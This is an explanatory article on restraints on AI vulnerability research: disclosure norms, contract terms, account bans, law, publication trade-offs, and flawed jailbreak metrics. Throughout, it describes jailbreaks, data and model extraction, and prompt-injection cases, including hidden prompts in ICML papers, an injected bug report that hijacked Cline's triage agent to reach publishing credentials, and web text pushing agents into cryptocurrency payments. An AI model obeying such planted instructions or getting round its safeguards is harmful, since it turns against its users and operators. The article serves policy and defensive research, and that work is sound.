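# Norms and legal restrictions on research into the vulnerabilities of AI systems

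## What is research into AI vulnerabilities, and what can restrain it?

AI vulnerability research is the search for ways to make an artificial intelligence system break its rules, leak information or fail. Researchers may send a chatbot requests that its developer trained it to refuse, plant instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read, or query a private model until its answers reveal part of its design. Developers need these findings to repair their systems, but attackers can often use them too, a property that policy writers call dual use. Five kinds of restraint can apply to this research: professional norms, advance review, contract terms, technical enforcement such as account bans, and law.

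### The main kinds of flaw

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. Road signs are a common example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, whether or not the output is dangerous. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get four commercial models to recite well-known books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. Both complied after a jailbreak, although GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

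The same experiments illustrate *training-data extraction*, which means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. The team recovered almost all of two public-domain books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and released line-by-line comparisons with the originals for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak, so training data can leak even when no one has defeated a refusal. These were the best runs, and most of the team's experiments on in-copyright books recovered a tenth of the text or less.

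In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's interest. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the overriding instructions. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used it on their own reviewers. The organizers added a line to each submitted paper, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

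*Model extraction* means recovering parts of a private model by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a team that worked out the hidden dimension of commercial language models, the number of values a model uses internally to represent each piece of text. Revealing this number does no harm by itself, but the developers had not made it public.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

People who report such problems use four overlapping terms for them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes a common reporting form, treats *flaw* as the broadest. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using the system. A flaw can exist without an attacker or a victim. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

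The paper gives *hazard* and *vulnerability* the same definition, "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident." Safety engineers use the first term, while security professionals use the second, usually with a software threat in mind. A chatbot that will recite a copyrighted novel has a flaw from the day it launches, which a safety engineer might log as a hazard and a security engineer as a vulnerability. If a customer uses the flaw to print pirated copies, both would call that event an incident.

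The word used for a problem can determine who will accept a report of it. Some of the twelve reporting systems the team compared accept only vulnerabilities, while the US government's cybersecurity agency accepts security incidents.

### Who does the work

Developers employ their own testers, and some also invite outside specialists to examine a model before release. Both groups work with permission. In computer security, *red team* originally meant a group authorized to imitate an adversary. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that AI researchers have stretched the term to cover outsiders who test released systems with or without the developer's consent. Consent greatly affects the restraints a tester faces, since an employee does not risk a ban for doing the job.

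Academics do much of the testing after release. In 2024 they concentrated on two families of models, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's. Anyone could download Llama and test it without risking an account. OpenAI's models were capable and widely used, and in the experience of Longpre and colleagues, the company often enforced its rules loosely. The risk of losing access was therefore already affecting which systems academics tested.

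Independent testers and hobbyists also do this research outside universities. An artist ran the tests that exposed what the artist and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attacked language models "in the wild", drew on participants with many different job titles, because formal red teams for these models barely existed at the time. Motives also vary. Among the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), some came to the work through competitions, one was checking models against the European Union's AI Act, and another cared most about fixing the problems that tests found.

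### Five restraints on one student

Consider a graduate student who studies copyright and finds a jailbreak that makes a commercial chatbot recite novels it normally refuses to reproduce.

A researcher who opens an account with an AI developer accepts its contract terms before she tests anything. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, among others, prohibited much research into vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. A developer could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue her. Good intentions would not protect her unless the developer had offered a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research that meets stated conditions. If she reports a jailbreak through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, she also accepts its rules on publication. In one version of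 its bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing.

Advance review requires someone to approve a study before it starts or before its results are published. The student may not face any such review, because university ethics boards exist mainly to protect human participants and her experiment has none. She could apply to a developer's researcher access program, if there is one, but Longpre and colleagues reported that applicants without connections to the company might never hear back. Waiting for a reply could then stop her study even if nobody refuses it.

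She is likely to run into technical enforcement while confirming the result, because she has to repeat the jailbreak and her requests may look the same as an abuser's in the developer's logs. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. This evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who had chosen to do the work, and the team withheld most details to protect them, so it shows that suspensions happened but not how often. The company whose product the student is about to criticize decides whether to ban her, and a ban could also end unrelated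 parts of her thesis that depend on the same model.

Professional norms, meaning what her peers expect of her, matter most once she has something to publish. Some norms are clear. In 2025, for instance, ICML ruled on hidden prompts in papers according to their purpose. It condemned prompts meant to sway AI-assisted reviewers as an attempt to subvert peer review, but accepted those meant to detect AI-written reviews (quoted in Willison, 2025). The student has less guidance. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers disagreed about whether to notify a company before publishing, and about whether to release the working prompts at all. Some showed their results only to close contacts.

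If she decides to tell the developer first, she may find nobody to tell. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw. Jailbreaks were among the problems that vendors' policies most often excluded. If her jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots, she has to find and notify each company herself, because recipients do not pass reports on by default, as Longpre and colleagues observe in the FLARE-AI paper.

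The law can restrain the student even if no one takes her to court. US anti-hacking and copyright statutes might give the developer grounds to sue, and some researchers keep results private because they are unsure whether they would be liable. In 2001, the security researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption system and withheld it for fear of prosecution under copyright law. In a few areas, the legal risk is more direct. If the student had been testing an image generator that produced sexual images of children, keeping the evidence could have been a crime.

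### How software security came to use deadlines

Long before chatbots existed, the software security field had to settle whom to tell about a vulnerability and how long to wait before publishing it. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, recounts that in the early years of computing, people who found a vulnerability quietly told the vendor. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, which verified reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Vendors had no deadline under this system. Many vulnerabilities stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to talk about them.

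Frustrated researchers turned to *full disclosure*, publishing their findings, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, so that public pressure would force a repair. CERT also changed course, announcing in October 2000 that it would release all vulnerability reports within 45 days, whether or not a patch was ready (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*).

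The quarrel peaked a year later, when Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, attacked the publication of step-by-step exploit instructions. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed to five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that had done billions of dollars of damage. All of them used vulnerabilities with published instructions, and some copied the published code down to the file names. Schneier replied that attackers sometimes know of a vulnerability months or years before the vendor does, and that without publication vendors would go back to denying vulnerabilities. He described the problem as a graph of danger over time. Danger rises as more people learn of a vulnerability, jumps when someone writes an automatic attack tool, and falls, though never to zero, as users install the patch. The aim is to minimize the area under the curve,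 and the two camps disagreed about whether secrecy or publicity does that better.

Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, and Schneier also condemned the release of easy-to-use attack tools. They disagreed about how much detail to publish and what should happen when a vendor does nothing. Schneier wanted researchers to give a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set, whereas Culp set no date. Culp's best evidence, the copied code, supports his claim that publication helped the worms' makers. But by his own account, vendors had already issued the patches, in some cases a year earlier, and users had not installed them, which weakens his case.

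*Coordinated disclosure*, in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period, became a common compromise. Microsoft dates its policy of that name to 2010, according to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*. The fixed deadline became prominent with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in software from Google and other companies. Its researchers had earlier tried coordinated disclosure without deadlines, and Willis (2020) recalls that around 2014 some fixes were taking more than six months. The team gave vendors 90 days. By July 2019, Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,629 vulnerabilities fixed within the deadline, 238 fixed in a 14-day grace period, and 60 disclosed without a patch, so 96.9% were fixed by the end of the grace period. These are the team's own figures and there is no comparison group of vendors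 without a deadline, but the contrast with the earlier delays is large.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to fix a vulnerability, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero now waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. Since starting a trial announced by Willis (2025), the team has also told the public that a report exists within about a week of sending it to the vendor, without giving the technical details. Other organizations use different periods, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days.

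AI researchers have adopted the 90-day disclosure deadline. Ahmed and colleagues, citing Project Zero as their model, notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and waited until December 9, when they could publish under the deadline. Three of the four companies acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the period ended.

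The volume of reports that AI can generate is straining software security. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic reports what its models find in other people's code. By November 2, 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities.

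## Does publishing an attack help attackers more than defenders?

The answer depends mostly on whether the flaw has a fix and how quickly the fix reaches everyone who runs the system. If a developer can repair the flaw within weeks, publication can prevent more harm than it causes, though warning the developer privately first usually works even better. If nobody can repair it, publication mainly helps attackers. Many flaws in AI systems fall between these cases, because a developer can block one jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it.

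### The argument for restraint

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can create a *data hazard*. A general idea can create an *idea hazard* if a capable person could work out the details, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. Pointing out information that is already public can create an *attention hazard*, because attackers have many methods to choose from and a warning about the most powerful ones saves them a long search.

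If the student who made a chatbot recite novels publishes her results without the prompt, she removes the data hazard. Readers still learn that such a prompt exists, roughly how it works and which chatbots are vulnerable to it.

The case for withholding a discovery is strongest when attackers could not have made it themselves, because researchers who publish it do the difficult part of the work for them. Bostrom observed that as defenders get better at finding their own worst weaknesses, their conclusions become more useful to an enemy. Publication also cannot be undone, whereas a researcher who waits can still publish later.

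In the paper, Bostrom catalogs the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, and does not conclude that secrecy is best. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire. For example, *Spycatcher*, which he considered a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### What decides the balance

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) took up the weighing that Bostrom had left aside by listing the factors that determine whether a publication will increase or reduce deliberate misuse. Their framework covers only security, so a paper that would increase misuse might still be worth publishing for its scientific value.

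Publishing an attack does little damage if attackers would have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since an intelligence agency may find a jailbreak unaided but most would-be abusers cannot. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same result, because every team could use that excuse. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

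AI is making independent discovery easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who had a working attack on a previously unknown software vulnerability. Google believed they had developed the attack with AI, the first such case its analysts had identified. The report also describes a state-sponsored group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyze known vulnerabilities and test attacks on them. Both cases involve ordinary software, but if attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks in the same way, keeping a jailbreak secret will protect users for less time.

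Attackers must also be able to apply what they read. Publication most helps those who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." Working code extends this zone to people with little skill, while a new idea without code mainly helps experts. Many online criminals seem to fall in this zone. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the criminal underground rarely if ever produces new classes of vulnerability and instead adapts the findings of academics, security companies and governments.

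Withholding code gives less protection than it did in 2020, because AI can now supply some of the skill an attacker lacks. *Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a way to turn jailbreak papers into reusable testing tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with a similar tool built from older software research. The tool, an add-on for an AI coding assistant, condensed more than 85,000 vulnerability cases that a Chinese bug bounty platform had collected between 2010 and 2016.

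Defenders gain from a publication only if it tells them something new or brings more people to work on the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers, might often have found the problem anyway. A small vendor is less likely to have done so, and if it also has no channel for reports, it may first learn of a flaw from a public warning.

Even a determined developer may have no fix to apply. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is part of a system's foundations or whether a superficial change could remove it. So far, prompt injection does not appear to have a superficial fix. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on." Developers can still block particular attacks, so it matters whether a researcher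 publishes one prompt, which may stop working within days, or a general method for writing new ones.

Any fix then has to reach the affected systems. In 2003, the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that no simple countermeasure was completely effective short of giving up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. A company that runs its own chatbot, by contrast, can change the system for every user at once.

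Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fix than locks. A developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Someone who uses a model for abuse also has good reason to keep the old version, unlike a building owner, who wants the new lock.

Central control does not guarantee a quick repair either. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher told the makers of the chatbot Grok in June about a flaw that let attackers steal users' chats, and that Grok was still leaking data in August. The same method had also defeated safety rules in Google's Gemini. Jailbreaks often work on more than one model, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) traces this to similarities in how models represent information internally. Notifying one company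 may therefore not be enough, and a publication that prompts one developer to act can expose the users of another that has not yet heard of the flaw.

### Why AI might differ from software

Software vulnerabilities do well on most of these tests. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to stop because it often exploits social habits. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that a software patch can't change.

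They saw two difficulties with relying on detectors to catch AI-generated fakes. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. When the team behind Grover, a fake-news generator built for research at the University of Washington, filtered out the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A detector may also be impractical. To catch an imitated voice, someone might have to monitor ordinary phone calls and put up with false alarms.

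Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion applies only partly to AI vulnerability research, because they were mainly concerned with AI as a tool for attacking people and institutions. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot is a flaw in a product that its developer can change, so it resembles a software vulnerability more closely than voice fraud does. The comparison with software does not hold for flaws that developers can only partly repair, or for models that people have already downloaded.

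### The case for openness

Supporters of publication argue that secrecy often protects bad designs. Security engineers dismiss "security through obscurity," meaning protection that fails as soon as an attacker learns how the system works. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argued that software flaws are hard to keep secret and that public knowledge of them spurs programmers to fix them. He considered militaries different, since an army would learn little from outsiders by publishing the location of its land mines.

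Jailbreaks are closer to software than to land mines in this respect, because anyone with an account can try to find one. Some criminals already treat jailbreaking as a conversational skill, and one forum user whom Hughes and colleagues quote described it as "social engineering," the hacker's term for manipulating people. An attack that ordinary users can find by trial and error will not stay secret for long. The argument is weaker for attacks that require specialist mathematics or large amounts of computing, since fewer people could rediscover them.

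Publication can also force a developer to act. In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, set up an AI agent to sort bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone could hide instructions in a bug report and use the agent to reach the credentials for publishing new versions of the tool. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), he reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, then sent follow-up emails and a direct message to the chief executive, but got no substantive reply. He published on February 9. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that the company had not addressed the report until then, and that it removed the vulnerable system within 30 minutes of publication.

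The repair was easy because Cline could switch the agent off, so the 39 days of silence were a failure of attention. Public pressure works well in such cases, but it cannot produce a repair that nobody knows how to make. The episode therefore offers little support for publishing a general method of prompt injection.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how these factors combine. Suppose a flaw leads to 10 harmful uses a week while few people know about it, and 100 a week after publication. Looking at the next 52 weeks, the researcher has three options.

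If a researcher who finds a flaw stays silent, nobody repairs it. If she publishes immediately, the developer repairs it in three weeks. If she notifies only the developer, the developer is under less pressure and takes 12 weeks, but the rate of abuse in the meantime is lower than if she had published immediately. She publishes after the repair, when the attack no longer works.

| Choice | Harmful uses if a fix exists | Harmful uses if no fix exists |
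|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 × 52 = 520 | 10 × 52 = 520 |
| Immediate publication | 100 × 3 = 300 | 100 × 52 = 5,200 |
| Private notice, publication only after a fix | 10 × 12 = 120 | 10 × 52 = 520 |

When a fix exists, private notice causes the least harm and silence the most. When no fix exists, immediate publication causes ten times as much harm as silence. A deadline does not help much in that case. If the researcher publishes after 12 weeks with the flaw still open, the total harm is 4,120 (12 weeks at 10, plus 40 weeks at 100).

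The researcher may not know whether the developer can repair the flaw in three weeks. If the chance of this is *p*, immediate publication leads on average to 300*p* + 5,200(1 − *p*) harmful uses, which is fewer than the 520 from silence only if *p* is above about 95.5%. With these figures, a researcher who has to choose between silence and immediate publication should publish only if she is almost certain that the developer can repair the flaw that quickly.

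Open-weight models create a mixed case because the developer can repair its own service but not the copies people have downloaded. Suppose the repair takes three weeks and half of the abuse takes place on downloaded copies. Publication then leads to 300 harmful uses before the repair and 50 a week for the remaining 49 weeks, a total of 2,750. In this example, publishing immediately is still far worse than silence, even though the flaw has a fix.

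The result also depends on how many attackers use a published method. If publication raised abuse to only 30 a week, the total over three weeks would be 90, and immediate publication would lead to less abuse than private notice. These totals are the area under the curve that Schneier proposed to minimize. They leave out what other researchers learn from a publication, which might prevent harm from later systems.

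### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced a similar choice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It announced the model but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure," borrowing the phrase from computer security. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters, the values a model learns in training, and then released larger versions over nine months.

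The intervals between GPT-2 releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In August 2019, OpenAI said it could still change its plan to release the largest version in response to malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings.

Neither happened, and OpenAI released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, OpenAI reported, its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the next largest, so withholding the largest seemed to offer little protection. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though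 it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The closest thing to a patch for GPT-2 was a program that detected its output. OpenAI's detector recognized text from the largest version about 95% of the time, which the company considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. OpenAI published the detector to help other researchers, but admitted that publishing it would also help adversaries evade detection.

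OpenAI could not control what others built. Before it had finished its staged release of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published their own replication to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication for only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later released a model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more important, because defenders needed the tools to study them.

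Opinions differed on what the experiment had achieved. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

The staged release of GPT-2 showed that a developer can use a delay to gather evidence, and that other people may copy a withheld result within months. It could not show whether the delay had prevented any harm, because OpenAI would have seen no visible misuse either if its caution had worked or if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

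### Do real attackers use published attacks?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that attackers readily copy simple jailbreaks but have been slow to adopt more sophisticated research. In January 2025, Google published a study of how state-backed groups and others had tried to misuse Gemini during the previous year. Fortune (2025) describes one group in the study that tried several publicly available jailbreak prompts to make Gemini write code. According to TechTarget, much of the research described unsuccessful attempts to exploit Gemini for significant gain.

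Many attackers do not need research papers to get past an AI system's safeguards. In November 2025, Google reported that some had done so by posing as students or researchers. In May 2026, its analysts described state-linked hackers who simply told Gemini to act as a security expert. Withholding academic work would do little to stop people who use such pretexts.

Hughes and colleagues conducted the broadest study of criminal communities, using 97,895 AI-related threads from underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 closely and later added data up to July 2026. Jailbreaks were a popular topic. Sellers offered supposedly criminal chatbots, but one group that claimed to have developed one admitted that anyone could match it with a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues found no notable discussion of the kind of complex adversarial prompting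 that appears in research papers.

They also found that repairs helped. After late 2024, forum users had increasing trouble finding jailbreaks for the main commercial chatbots, and those they found usually worked for a week or less. In the worked example, publishing a single prompt of this kind may therefore do limited harm, because the high rate of abuse does not last. Some users switched to downloaded models, which they described as "frozen in time" because established jailbreaks kept working on them. These models were slower and much less capable, which limited the harm, but this limit will weaken as downloadable models improve.

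Prompt injection shows a similar delay between research and crime. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Analysts looked for known patterns, used Gemini to classify the results and checked the remaining cases by hand. Many of the injections came from research papers and educational posts about the problem. Others were pranks, or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. The analysts found few attempts to steal data, and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

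The number of malicious injections nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search also missed most social media and might have missed unusual wording, so it could have overlooked the more skilled attackers. Later reports are consistent with growing interest. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Low uptake in the first year after publication is therefore weak evidence that a method will stay unused.

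Model extraction attracts a different kind of attacker. In February 2026, Google (2026) said it had seen frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world, but no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-linked groups it tracks. Companies that try to copy a rival's model probably employ people who can understand the research, and perhaps some who could have done it themselves.

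All of this evidence has gaps. Google sees mainly the abuse it detects, and has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work. Criminals who succeed have little reason to explain their methods on a forum. None of these studies compares the abuse of a particular flaw before and after its publication. A researcher would need that comparison to replace the invented 10 and 100 with real figures.

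The attack on Cline is one of the few that someone has traced to a researcher's work. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that an intruder had attacked Cline in late January, almost two weeks before Khan's article appeared. The intruder had copied test material that Khan had left in a public code repository while waiting for a reply. Khan also saw signs that the intruder had used an attack tool he had released earlier. When Cline replaced its credentials in February, it deleted the wrong one, and on February 17 someone used the one that was still active to publish an unauthorized version of Cline. That version was available for about eight hours and installed an extra, harmless program. Bargury concluded that the intruder was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw.

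## Is the published research sound enough to be worth its risks?

Much of the research is sound proof that a safeguard can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often safeguards fail or which system is safest. A single working jailbreak, checked by a person, shows that a chatbot's refusals are not dependable. Most papers also report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a study counts as defeating a safeguard. They use this rate to rank attacks or models, but many of these rankings are unreliable.

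Unreliable results weaken the case for publishing an attack. As a remedy, some critics want researchers to write fewer jailbreak papers, while others want them to measure the same things better.

### How attack success rate misleads

To calculate an attack success rate, a team collects requests that a model should refuse, rewrites them using the attack and sends them to the model. A *grader*, which may be a person, a simple text search or another language model, marks each response as a success or a failure. The rate is usually the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

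Graders make mistakes, and if an attack rarely works, most of its apparent successes may be errors. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the problem as a formula:

reported rate = (share of real successes the grader catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of requests, and the grader catches every success but also counts 10% of failures as successes. The reported rate is 2% + (10% × 98%) = 11.8%, almost six times the true rate.

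A grader can also make one model look safer than another when both are equally vulnerable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks succeed on each of two models, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Yet it reports success rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it tends to miss successful attacks on the first and count failed attacks as successes on the second. In practice, one team noticed that its graders often marked one safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

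Extra attempts also raise the success rate. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each attempt has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). Grader errors accumulate in the same way, so an attack that never works can appear to succeed on most requests.

| Attempts per request | Attack works 5% of the time, perfect grader | Attack never works, grader wrongly flags 10% of failures |
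|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99% |

Studies that allow different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable, but researchers compare them anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. The rival was judged on one response per request, while the paper's own method was judged on the most promising of 392. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed 98% of the time.

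Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak. They sent it 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best had scored 88% and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate jailbreaks achieve little more than repeating the request would. Llama 2 is an old model, but repetition raises the chance of at least one success on any model whose answers vary.

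Some of the 160 requests should not have counted as harmful, so a model that answered them had not failed. One asked how adult website subscriptions work. Of ten requests about political activities, the team judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting how many attempts they allowed, how often the grader erred on each model and how a new attack compares with repeating the plain request. Readers can rarely correct the results themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined the attack success rate ambiguously and that the released code often didn't include its calculation.

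### Jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

Many early studies counted any response other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading this was by trying to reproduce a claim that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. GPT-4 responded, but mostly with empty or incoherent answers. The original paper had printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to give bomb-making instructions, but the full answers contained nothing about explosives that a reader could act on.

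The team then tested the graders. It ran 17 jailbreaks on four models and paid five people to rate the responses, stopping at 1,361 when the $2,500 budget ran out. On a scale from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (fully harmful), a text search for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average, and a commonly used grader based on GPT-4 scored them 0.21 too high. The text search also tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones.

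StrongREJECT, the team's own grader, gives refusals a zero and scores other responses by how specific and convincing they are. Its scores were only 0.01 too high on average, as were those of HarmBench, a grader that another team released at about the same time. Souly and colleagues explained the gap by showing that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. Such a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker who needs working code if the model can no longer write it.

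These results are from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, and current models may lose less of their ability under attack. One of the four models also had no safety training left, and the team added it because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three. The experiment is therefore better evidence about graders than about how dangerous jailbreaks were in 2024.

Exaggerated results distort the decision to publish by making both the risks and the benefits look larger than they are. An empty jailbreak, which gets a model to answer but not usefully, helps both attackers and defenders less than would be expected from its success rate. A developer may also spend time blocking it that would have been better spent on a real flaw.

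The definition of a successful jailbreak now has consequences outside research. In 2026 a reported jailbreak led to an export control on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to the security expert Kate Moussouris, quoted by Willison, researchers had asked the model to review code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code and, in a manual process with several steps, turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris found it absurd to call this a jailbreak, because fixing bugs is what coding models are for. A grader that checked only for useful output after a refusal would have counted this as a success, while one that checked whether the model had broken a rule might not have.

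### Measurement rules for a shared benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has published a jailbreak test that addresses several of these problems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent the same 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this increase of 7.57 percentage points the *resilience gap*. Without the plain requests for comparison, the jailbreaks would have appeared to account for the whole 18.65%.

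MLCommons also requires a check of the automated grader against human judgment, and it publishes the result even when it is unflattering. On 859 responses that people had labeled, the grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would have marked at least 37.9% of all responses in the benchmark unsafe, about twice the reported share. It must therefore have wrongly flagged safe responses less often in the benchmark, so nobody can correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

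The human labels also have limits. Nine reviewers agreed closely on which responses in an initial batch of 40 were unsafe, but one person labeled all the rest.

MLCommons also has a rule against publishing a model's score for a particular type of harm until it can attach a margin of error. The benchmark has 24 requests for each type, so one response changes a model's baseline score by more than four percentage points. Even with all eight models combined, the baseline rate of 1.56% for violent crime comes from three unsafe responses out of 192.

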